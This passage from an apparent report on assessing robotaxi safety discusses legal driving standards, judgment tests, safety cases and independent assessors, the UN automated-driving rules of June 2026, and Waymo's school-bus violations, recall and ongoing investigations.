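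However, 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit that NTSB gives for the street where the crash happened. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* contends that the car had probably been breaking a 15 mph school limit moments earlier. A car that crawled past every queue of traffic would also be a nuisance and might tempt other drivers into risky overtaking.

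Researchers could settle part of this by recording how fast people drive along 24th Street at 8:30 on school mornings. Waymo's car was less cautious than attentive drivers if most of them pass the queue at 10 mph, and more cautious if most pass it at 20 mph. But the recordings would show only how people normally drive, and on some streets most people drive too fast.

### The careful and competent driver in law

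The legal standard for driving covers how a driver approaches a hazard as well as how they react to it. In Britain, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Courts consider the circumstances the driver should have been aware of, which at a school would include the time of day.

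The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the UK government to draw up safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is more demanding than matching the average driver. European rules also compare an automated vehicle with a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle", and Op den Camp and de Gelder say that turning this into numbers is still an open problem.

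In American law, negligence is the failure to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) propose holding computer drivers to the same standard and making the manufacturer responsible for any breach. In their main example, an automated car runs a red light and kills someone at a crosswalk. In their view, a low death rate across the fleet should not excuse the manufacturer, just as 40 years without a crash would not excuse a human driver.

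Koopman and Widen's proposal also covers poor decisions behind crashes that are mostly someone else's fault. They describe a case, based on a real crash, in which a robotaxi turns left in front of a speeding car. The robotaxi predicts that the other driver will slow down to turn, as the lane markings require. When the driver goes straight on, the robotaxi stops in the oncoming lane and the two collide. The speeding driver may bear more of the legal blame, but a sensible person would have let that car pass first. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to show that their cars do better than human drivers both in crashes they cause and in total crashes.

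A negligence standard works well for the red-light case, because breaking a traffic law without an excuse usually counts as negligence automatically. The Santa Monica case is harder because, if the car was within the speed limit when the girl appeared, a court would have to decide whether a prudent driver would have gone more slowly, and reasonable juries might disagree. A computer driver at least leaves better evidence than a person, since its logs can record what it detected and when.

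Courts also see a very unrepresentative sample of driving. They usually consider a decision only after it has hurt someone, and most careless decisions hurt nobody. A car could pass a hundred schools too fast before a child ran out at one of them. Negligence law can therefore compensate injured people and give companies a reason to be careful, but it does little to help decide whether to release a car that has no record yet.

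Waymo researchers have proposed the term "drivership" for the behaviour that people expect of a good driver, which goes beyond avoiding crashes. The term is useful because a car that never hits anyone may still give an ambulance crew or a cyclist reason to complain. It describes what a test should cover but does not provide a score.

### Asking people to rate the driving

One way to score driving judgment is to ask experts. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which trained assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of the driving. Researchers then look for formulas that match those opinions, such as a range of acceptable distances to the car in front. They can apply the same formulas to an automated car.

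So far the researchers have shown that this can work for following distance on motorways. Following distance is much simpler to assess than judgment, because it involves only one or two measurements and assessors see thousands of examples in a day's driving. Passing a school involves many more things at once, and the right speed may depend on whether a child in the queue has just opened a car door. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that the work would have to expand significantly to cover the full variety of situations and the driving cultures of different European countries.

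A panel could also help judge the Santa Monica collision, if its members did not know the outcome. Researchers could show them the car's video, stopped two seconds before the girl appeared, mixed in with recordings of other streets where nothing happened. The panel would say how fast a careful driver should be going in each video. If most members chose 10 mph for 24th Street, that would be much better evidence against the car than the opinion of people who had already seen it hit a child.

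Language models could rate far more driving than a human panel could watch, and they can already describe a street scene in some detail. Before anyone relied on their ratings, researchers would need to compare them with trained assessors' ratings, especially for unusual scenes, where agreement is probably lowest. A language model may also have the same gaps as the driving software if both learned from similar data.

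### Agreeing on the content and the score

Designers of a judgment test first have to agree on what good judgment is. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) reports a lack of consensus even on how to evaluate the technology's safety. When the test is of judgment, people also disagree about manners and convenience. After a pedestrian had left the crosswalk, for example, Autoware usually waited several more seconds before moving. Liu and colleagues count long waits as excessive caution because they make traffic less efficient and may lead to rear-end crashes, but a person who walks slowly might well prefer them.

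Assessors then need to score the same driving in the same way. Simple agreement can be misleading when most driving is good. Suppose two assessors each approve 90 of 100 recordings. If each chose which 90 to approve at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100. If they agree on 90, that is only 8 of the 18 possible agreements beyond chance, or 44%. They may disagree about most of the recordings that either of them rejected, which are the ones that matter.

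A collision count avoids this problem, which is a large part of its appeal. But a car that passed the school queue at 17 mph would get the same score as one that passed it at 10 mph on every morning when no child ran out.

### When developers know the questions

NHTSA reasonably wants to give manufacturers certainty, since a company that may face a recall should be able to find out what the law requires. That certainty also lets developers train their cars for the test. For ordinary skills this does little harm if the test covers the full range of cases, because a car that has learned to handle every realistic cut-in has the skill the assessors wanted.

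The same approach doesn't work for judgment, which is needed in situations that no rule or practised skill covers. Once a test includes a child getting out of a car near a school, engineers can write a rule for queues outside schools. The rule makes the streets a little safer, but that test item no longer shows whether the car can work out for itself that a queue outside a swimming pool calls for the same care.

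Assessors could publish the general topics of a test and keep the particular situations secret. They would need to replace each situation after use, because the developer would have a recording of it. They could also repeat some old situations alongside new ones of similar difficulty. If a car passed 99% of the old situations and 80% of the new ones, its developer probably trained it for the test.

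A convincing test would need many unfamiliar situations. A car that fails 3% of them still has a 4.8% chance of passing 100, since 0.97^100 is about 0.048. By the zero-event bound, a perfect score on 100 situations therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets an unfamiliar situation once every 10,000 miles, a 3% failure rate would mean 12 failures a week.

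Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 would require the car to pass about 3,000 unfamiliar situations without failing, and the assessors could use each situation only once. They would also have to sample situations roughly in proportion to how often they occur on the road, and nobody knows how to do that for situations nobody has thought of yet.

### Do the scores predict anything?

The most important evidence for a test would be that cars with higher scores later behave better on the road. Psychologists validate a test for pilots or bus drivers by giving it to hundreds of candidates and following their careers, but there are only a handful of robotaxi companies. If four of them took a test, their ranking by score would match their ranking by later crash rate one time in 24 by chance alone. With three companies, the rankings would match by chance one time in six.

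Determining which of two automated-vehicle companies has the lower crash rate could take years. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If a competitor had twice that rate, researchers would need about 54 serious crashes between the two fleets to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. Each fleet would have to drive about 1.6 billion miles, which would take nearly eight years at 4 million miles a week. By then both companies would have replaced their software many times. Crashes caused by poor judgment are only some of the total, so comparing those would take even longer.

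A successful test would also become harder to validate once regulators used it. If they kept every car that failed off the road, researchers would have road data only for cars with good scores. Small differences between good scores may predict very little, even when the test reliably catches bad cars.

Researchers can get more data by counting frequent events, such as when a car brakes hard near pedestrians, gets stuck, blocks an emergency vehicle or needs a person to correct its decision. However, a car that rarely brakes hard may be anticipating danger well or failing to detect it. Researchers could also compare successive software versions from one company, which would give them dozens of scores instead of four. These scores are less independent, because each version inherits most of its behaviour from the previous one.

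A more informative study would compare situations as well as companies. Before each release, independent assessors would test the new version on many kinds of unfamiliar scene and publish which kinds it handled worst. After six months, they would check whether its real incidents were concentrated in those kinds, adjusting for how often the fleet had met each kind. Hundreds of minor incidents in one fleet could provide evidence that a ranking of four companies cannot. The companies would have to share their incident records, including near misses they do not currently have to report.

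## Assembling and assessing the safety case

A company that wants to release a robotaxi may have millions of crash-free miles from another city, thousands of simulated encounters, a long list of hazards and some indirect evidence about the car's judgment. Engineers use a safety case to work out whether all this shows that the car is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The railway, aerospace and shipping industries use safety cases too.

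### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car does not hit people who step out from behind parked vans". The evidence might be 200 track runs in which the car stopped for a dummy every time. The argument is the set of reasons why those runs support the claim: the dummy looks like a person to the sensors, the distances match those on real streets, and the cars on the street run the same software as the test car.

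Reviewers often find that the weak point is in the argument rather than the evidence. For example, if every test run used an adult-sized dummy, the results may be accurate but still not show how the vehicle responds to children.

Engineers split a large claim into subclaims until each is small enough to support directly. They often draw the result as a tree, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation.

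### A safety case for one city

Suppose a company wants to run 50 robotaxis in a city where it has never carried passengers. Its top claim is that these 50 cars are acceptably safe to carry the public without a driver on the mapped streets of the city centre, at up to 30 mph, except in snow or floods. A small version of its safety case might look like this.

| Subclaim | Main evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
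|---|---|---|
| In ordinary traffic, the cars injure people much less often than human drivers do | Driverless record in other cities, plus scenario tests built from local recordings | This city has trams, and the others did not |
| The design deals with every serious hazard | Hazard lists from two separate teams, and a check for each requirement | A serious hazard that neither team listed |
| A car that cannot continue reaches a safe stop | Tests with deliberately broken parts, and frequent checks of the backup | One fault disables both the main system and the backup |
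| Staff can help stranded cars and emergency crews on a bad day | A drill with dark traffic signals and a cut data link | Real demand exceeds anything in the drill |
| In situations that no rule or practised skill covers, the cars act cautiously enough | Tests on unseen variants, blind ratings by a panel, and the record elsewhere | The cars pass the tests but fail on the street |

A doubt doesn't always invalidate the safety case. The company could address the doubt about trams by recording and testing encounters with them. It could also keep its cars off streets with tram lines and narrow the top claim to exclude those streets.

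The five subclaims are not enough, because none covers someone hacking the fleet, a battery fire, or a mechanic refitting a sensor at the wrong angle. A reviewer who checked only the evidence in each row would miss these gaps, so the company also needs a reason to think that its subclaims are enough.

Small doubts also add up. If the company is 95% confident in each of the five subclaims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 77% confident that all five are true. To be 95% confident that all five are true, it needs to be about 99% confident in each.

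### The claim about judgment

The fifth subclaim has the weakest support. All the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody has shown that variant tests, panel ratings or a good record elsewhere predict what a car will do in a situation its engineers did not foresee. An honest safety case would include an admission such as "We have not shown that these cars have the judgment of a licensed adult. We rely on limits that reduce how often they need it and how much harm results if they lack it."

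The company can then give a reason for each limit. Driving at no more than 30 mph gives the car more time to react and makes collisions less severe. Staying away from schools at drop-off time avoids a situation where drivers need a lot of foresight.

Limiting the fleet to 50 cars is meant to keep injuries from mishandled unfamiliar situations rare. Suppose the software passes 300 unseen variants without a failure, which by the zero-event bound rules out failure rates above about 1%. Suppose also that a car meets an unfamiliar situation every 10,000 miles, and that one mishandled situation in 20 injures somebody. The cars would then cause at most one such injury per 20 million miles on average, and 50 cars driving 150 miles a day would take about seven years to cover that distance.

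These assumptions could be badly wrong. If unfamiliar situations are ten times as common, and the cars mishandle 10% of them because the variants did not resemble the street, they would cause five injuries per million miles, which is worse than the 3.8 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo expects of human drivers where its cars operate. In a year, 50 cars would injure about 14 people this way, and 3,000 cars about 820. The limit on fleet size reduces how many people get hurt before the company finds out that it was wrong, though it does not make any single ride safer.

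### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method that requires developers to look for reasons why their own claims might be false. These reasons, called defeaters, include the doubts in the one-city case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

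The method allows only five kinds of step in an argument. Most steps depend on a side claim, an extra statement that must be true for the step to work.

| Step | In the one-city case | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Make a vague claim concrete | "Acceptably safe" becomes a set of limits on injuries and behaviour | The limits capture what people mean by safe |
| Substitute one claim for another | "Safe in this city" becomes "safe in Phoenix" | The two cities are alike in the ways that matter |
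| Split a claim into parts | The top claim becomes five subclaims | The five leave nothing out |
| Calculate | 300 passes become a failure rate below 1% | The tests resemble the street |
| Bring in evidence | A test log supports the claim that the car passed | The log is accurate and comes from the same software |

Assurance 2.0 also draws on confirmation theory, which is about how much a piece of evidence should change one's belief in a claim. This depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the hypothetical driving test described earlier, competent and brittle designs each passed 90% of the time, so a pass did not help distinguish them. If 90% of competent designs but only 10% of brittle ones pass a test on unseen variants, a pass multiplies the odds that a design is competent rather than brittle by nine.

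Bloomfield and Rushby aim for confidence so well founded that no credible new information would overturn it. Engineers might reach that level of confidence in a brake controller, but they are far from it with a car's judgment, where a single video of a robotaxi driving through a police cordon could change a reasonable person's mind.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Warwick and one at the British developer Wayve, have built a template on this method and applied it to cars that use end-to-end learning. At each of three stages (requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release), developers consider six factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. Thinking about people might lead a team to ask who refits the sensors after a repair, a question the one-city case overlooked. But a team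 can complete the template and still miss a hazard, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring confidence and avoiding confirmation bias are still problems for Assurance 2.0.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The people who write a safety case usually want the car to be released, so they may search harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. A long document can also make everyone assume that somebody has checked it.

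Car companies often write the safety argument last. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) reports from experience that this "wrapping up" view is widespread in the industry. Engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. For example, a company with plenty of data from sunny weather may write a strong argument about sun and a weak one about rain. The paper cites research linking this bias to severe incidents, including some in aviation.

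In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had failed to deal with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. A robotaxi company with a long crash-free record could easily make the same mistake. However, the Nimrod's design flaws were much older than its safety case, so doing without one would not have saved the crew.

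Loba and colleagues want engineers to start the safety argument while the car is still a concept and revise it with every design change. This would reveal missing evidence while it is still easy to obtain. If Cruise's engineers had written down early on that a car must not move after an impact until the space under it is clear, they would have had to ask which sensor could detect that. But the engineers who design the car would still be writing the argument, and starting earlier gives them longer to become attached to it, so someone else has to look for its flaws.

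### UL 4600 and independent assessors

UL 4600, a standard that Koopman helped to write, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address, including things developers tend to forget, such as maintenance. Checking the one-city case against this list would reveal that it omits the mechanic and the hacker. The standard does not set a pass mark for driving, so each company chooses its own targets and argues that they are good enough. This makes the choice of assessor very important.

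In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor who works for the head of engineering. The head of engineering will get a huge bonus if the robotaxi launches on time, and threatens to fire the assessor and ruin their reputation if they don't sign off. Koopman thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone to routinely work against their own interests. He calls a review independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer.

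ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, defines levels of independence for reviewers. The strictest level requires a reviewer from outside the department that did the work. This helps little if both departments report to an executive whose job depends on the launch.

According to Koopman, UL 4600 goes further and requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and explain why they are competent. They must have taken no part in developing the car, and their managers must be sufficiently independent of the design team's managers. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. A consultant who helped a company prepare for its assessment therefore cannot carry it out. Koopman also warns that an assessor with millions of dollars in stock options has a strong reason to approve the launch even if nobody applies pressure.

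Assessors may also lack the relevant competence. An expert in aircraft safety may not know that a learned driver can steer round roadworks marked with cones but drive into the same roadworks when the cones are missing. An assessor who doesn't know this could easily accept poor evidence for the subclaim about judgment.

Koopman also asks what happens when the assessor says no. If the company cannot launch without a positive assessment, its managers have a reason to fix the car, whereas they can ignore a board that only gives advice. But a company that chooses and pays its assessor may look for a lenient one, so it would be better for a regulator to choose.

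A regulator could test the assessors too, by planting flaws in a safety case. If the assessors found 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones, they probably found about three-quarters of the real flaws and missed about ten. That estimate of missed flaws would be too low if the real flaws were harder to spot than the planted ones.

### What the top claim should promise

The claim in the one-city case is that the cars are "acceptably safe", and people disagree about what that should mean. The simplest answer is positive risk balance, meaning less total harm than human driving. Its supporters can point out that adding conditions may lead to more deaths. If a fleet would prevent 40 deaths a year among people in cars but cause five more among pedestrians, blocking it would result in 35 more deaths a year.

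Koopman and Widen want the cars to reduce total harm without driving negligently or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The five pedestrians in the example get little of the benefit, and nobody asked whether they accepted the trade.

The two positions lead to different conclusions about Waymo. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, including crashes with pedestrians, but they have also passed stopped school buses, which is illegal and therefore usually negligent. Under Koopman and Widen's approach, these violations are a reason to restrict the cars now, whereas under a single total they would matter only if children were hurt often enough to change it.

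Extra conditions also require more data. A fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If a sixth of those killed are pedestrians, showing the same for pedestrians takes about 1.65 billion miles without a pedestrian death. For smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, no software version will be in use long enough for crash counts to show whether it is safe enough, so the company has to rely on tests and design instead.

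The company can often meet an extra condition without giving up the benefits. For example, it could keep its cars off roads with school buses until it fixes the problem, and carry passengers everywhere else. This is a good reason to make each condition a separate subclaim, because a failed subclaim, unlike a total, shows engineers what to fix or avoid. The two sides really conflict only when there is no fix and the fleet would still save lives overall.

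In a report, the Scottish Law Commission considered requiring automated vehicles to be safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful one, or as safe as a human driver who does not cause an at-fault accident. Some of the people it consulted thought all three standards were too low. The UK Parliament chose the standard of careful and competent drivers. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles* (2026), a consultation document, covers careful and competent behaviour and overall improvement in road safety under separate headings.

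### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life. They must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, they must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

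The forum adopted two versions because countries regulate vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries in the 1958 agreement on accepting one another's approvals. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. In both versions, the safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. An approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may review it under the global regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

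Neither version has an immediate effect on the road. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. Countries in the 1998 agreement have to bring the global regulation into their own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each is expected to start that process for all or part of the text, and to give written reasons if it cannot adopt it. China says its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

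Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This approach suits a technology that nobody knows how to test fully, but it makes the public's protection depend on how good the assessors are.

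The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' lobby in Washington, supported the global regulation but objected to many clauses in the early 2026 draft.

| Draft requirement | The Alliance's objection |
|---|---|
| Drive at least as well as a competent and careful human | Nobody has an agreed way to measure this |
| Driving behaviour must not cause collisions | No system can meet an absolute rule |
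| Comply with traffic rules | State and local rules vary and often call for discretion |
| After a collision, stay still unless a road safety agent directs otherwise | Help may be far away |
| Have the safety case independently reviewed | The draft does not say whether reviewers must come from outside, or what qualifications they need |

The first three requirements set several conditions that must all be met, much as Koopman and Widen want. The Alliance wants to replace them with a requirement for the absence of unreasonable risk. That standard would allow for collisions that no car could avoid, but unreasonable risk is no easier to measure.

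A rule similar to the one about staying still would have stopped Cruise's robotaxi from dragging a woman along the road in 2023. The Alliance has a point about remote places, but an exception for immediate danger would address it better than dropping the rule.

The Alliance also says that NHTSA has no legal authority to review a safety case before release, and that no country has the technical capacity to do so in the depth the draft requires. The Alliance has an obvious interest in avoiding such reviews, but if it is right about capacity, approval authorities will depend heavily on what companies tell them.

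The Alliance's concern about lawsuits is harder to dismiss. In the United States, injured people can demand a company's internal documents, and the Alliance wants protection against courts treating safety analyses as admissions. If a company honestly writes "we have not shown that these cars have good judgment", a plaintiff's lawyer can use that sentence against it. Without some protection, companies have a reason to leave their doubts out of the safety case, which would make it far less useful. But too much protection could let a company write down a known danger, release the car anyway and keep the document out of court. Lawmakers might protect a company's record of its doubts without protecting its decision to ignore them.

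### Who counts as competent and careful

Countries have been working on guidance for the new rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and could use reference driver models, rules of behaviour or both. No approach would count as better than another.

This leaves companies free to choose how they assess their cars' behaviour. In the Santa Monica collision, Waymo's car did better than a model driver who started at the same speed, but it would have broken a rule requiring cars to pass queues outside schools at 10 mph. A company could choose the method that favours its car, so an assessor should ask for the results of both methods and an explanation of any disagreement.

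### Changes under discussion

Countries began proposing amendments within months. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, the European Commission suggested that companies have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan could have helped Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. The Commission also wants to separate the duties of the company that builds the system from those of the company that runs the service.

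Britain proposed looking at how a car should behave when it expects remote help and none arrives. It also found drafting faults in the rules, including requirements with no means of assessing them and a logically inconsistent definition of a "critical occurrence", which companies must report. Another British paper considers letting a supplier get approval for an ADS separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle model, but suppliers might withhold information from carmakers, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible after a crash.

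Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, which rely on a single network. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash. In the safety case, engineers cannot easily split a claim about one large network into claims about perception, prediction and planning, so they have to rely more on tests of the whole car and on separate checks of the network's output.

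The definition of a road user is still undecided. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals, which the draft already mentioned among the things a car may encounter. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to consider the proposal further.

In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may include a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The UN working group next meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda includes safety cases, end-to-end systems and the competent and careful driver. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If Regulation 185 enters into force on schedule, authorities could approve vehicles under the original text for about two years before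 those drafts are due.

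## Checking safety after release

A safety case describes the roads, software and company procedures at the time of approval. A few months later, the city may have moved its bus stops, the company will have changed its software, and some of the original assumptions will have proved false. The UN rules of June 2026 will therefore require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles. Crash counts alone are a poor way to do this, because a fleet can behave dangerously for months before it hurts anyone.

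### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity tied to a claim in the safety case, so that a bad reading shows that the claim is false. Schubert, Loba and colleagues say its purpose is to assess whether the assumptions behind the claim hold (*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, 2026).

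American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires drivers in both directions to stop. A company might claim that its cars fail to stay stopped in at most one of every 10,000 encounters with such a bus. If the claim is true and its fleet has 3,000 encounters a week, the company should expect an average of at most 1.2 failures every four weeks. The company could set two thresholds.

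| Failures in four weeks | Chance of this many if the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 70% | Review the recording within a day and look for the cause |
| 4 or more | 3% | Treat the claim as false, and keep the cars away from school buses until engineers have fixed the problem |

If an update raised the failure rate to one in 1,000, the fleet would have its fourth failure after about nine days on average. If one failure in 100 injured a child, the first injury would come after about 33 weeks, so the indicator would typically give more than seven months' warning. Acting on the second failure would be faster, but a fleet only just meeting its target would have two or more failures in a third of all four-week periods.

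Some quantities are hard to measure directly. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to detect pedestrians at a crosswalk. The car cannot count people it did not detect, so engineers use substitutes, such as how much several networks disagree about a scene. A car that fails to detect a school bus's stop arm will likewise record an uneventful trip, but many school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, which gives an independent count.

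### The school bus violations of 2025

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In one case, on 22 September, a car came out of a side street beside a bus and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the road past the stop arm. A media report about this led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA considered earlier incidents of the same kind likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

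Waymo had meanwhile found a cause. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

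Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in how often cars passed school buses and identified the fault. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

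So monitoring revealed a problem that would not have appeared in crash counts. But the decision came 38 days after the first known case, and updating the whole fleet took another 18 days. The cars continued to encounter school buses during that time.

The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, about 1.5 a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. In one, a student was still in the road. The Robot Report adds that the district said five came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Some of the cars may not have received the finished remedy by then, so those five violations do not show that it failed.

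The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Every car already had the new software by then, so the recall itself did not change how they drove. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

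### Violations after the remedy

The violations continued. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that on 19 December, a Waymo car in Austin drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By late January, the count had reached 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta.

Austin had four new violations between 20 November and 23 January. Allowing for holidays, that period contained roughly six school weeks, so the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced nine. At that rate, the chance of four or fewer would be about 5%. The remedy probably helped, but it did not stop the violations.

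One of the four had a different kind of cause. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students on the other side of East Oltorf Street in Austin, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth driver passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

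Another violation followed two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA uses recall queries to examine whether a recall's remedy worked, and they can lead to a further recall. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

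### What remains under investigation

The records show that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in both cities, that they kept doing so after 17 November 2025, and that a remote assistant gave a wrong answer on 12 January. Waymo provided the explanation of the August fault. NHTSA is still assessing whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin cases.

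Most incidents came after the remedy, but the period after it was also much longer, so the finding is less damning than it sounds. If there had been 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the remedy was complete and 60 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come afterwards, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 2. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), based on the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

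Waymo's statement about citations is stronger evidence than the summer school closure might suggest. The 12 citations linked to the August fault came in about seven weeks. At that rate, the company would have received about 20 in the first 12 weeks of the new school year, but it reports none. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it, so citations measure violations only indirectly. Both statements can be true if the first remedy was incomplete and later changes worked better.

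### Perception, rules, judgment or the human link

The August fault was mainly a conflict between two rules. The car had recognised the bus and was stopping or had stopped. A faulty prediction then activated the rule about getting out of the way, which took priority over the rule about staying still. Waymo's remedy reversed that priority.

One could also call this a lack of judgment, because a person knows that a bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to get past. The remedy resolves this conflict but does not help the car resolve conflicts that engineers have not discovered. The August release also cannot explain the whole series, since Atlanta's first case came in May.

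On 12 January, the car was right to stop and request help when its software was uncertain. The human assistant answered wrongly, possibly because the video was unclear or because passing traffic made the bus look inactive. But engineers had also designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past a bus. An unnecessary wait takes a minute or so, whereas driving on could kill a child, so the car should need stronger evidence to go than to stay. For example, it could wait for a second assistant to agree whenever its software still estimated a substantial probability that the stop arm was extended.

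Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo what part remote assistants played around school buses and under what criteria they could let a car proceed. It also asked for the exact software version in each incident and the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered. With this information, investigators could calculate a failure rate for each version and distinguish old faults from new ones.

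### Verifying a remedy

Engineers should start by reproducing the failure, replaying the recordings with the old software. If it does not drive past the bus again, the test is missing something, and a pass by the new software is weak evidence that the fix works. They should then vary the scene, with the bus on a wider road, half hidden by a van, or just starting to extend its stop arm.

They also need to test for the opposite mistake. Waymo's cars need to get out of the way of priority vehicles, and a fix that made them stay put too often could block a fire engine. The fix reached the first cars six days after the committee's decision. Waymo reports that validation was successful, but its recall report does not describe the tests.

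After release, the fleet's encounters show whether the remedy works on the street. In January 2026, Peña said that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If, for illustration, the cars had 3,000 encounters and three violations a week, the old failure rate would be one in 1,000. The zero-event bound then gives the number of encounters without a violation that Waymo needs to be 95% confident that the failure rate has fallen.

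| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Time at 3,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 weeks |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 weeks, or almost three school years |

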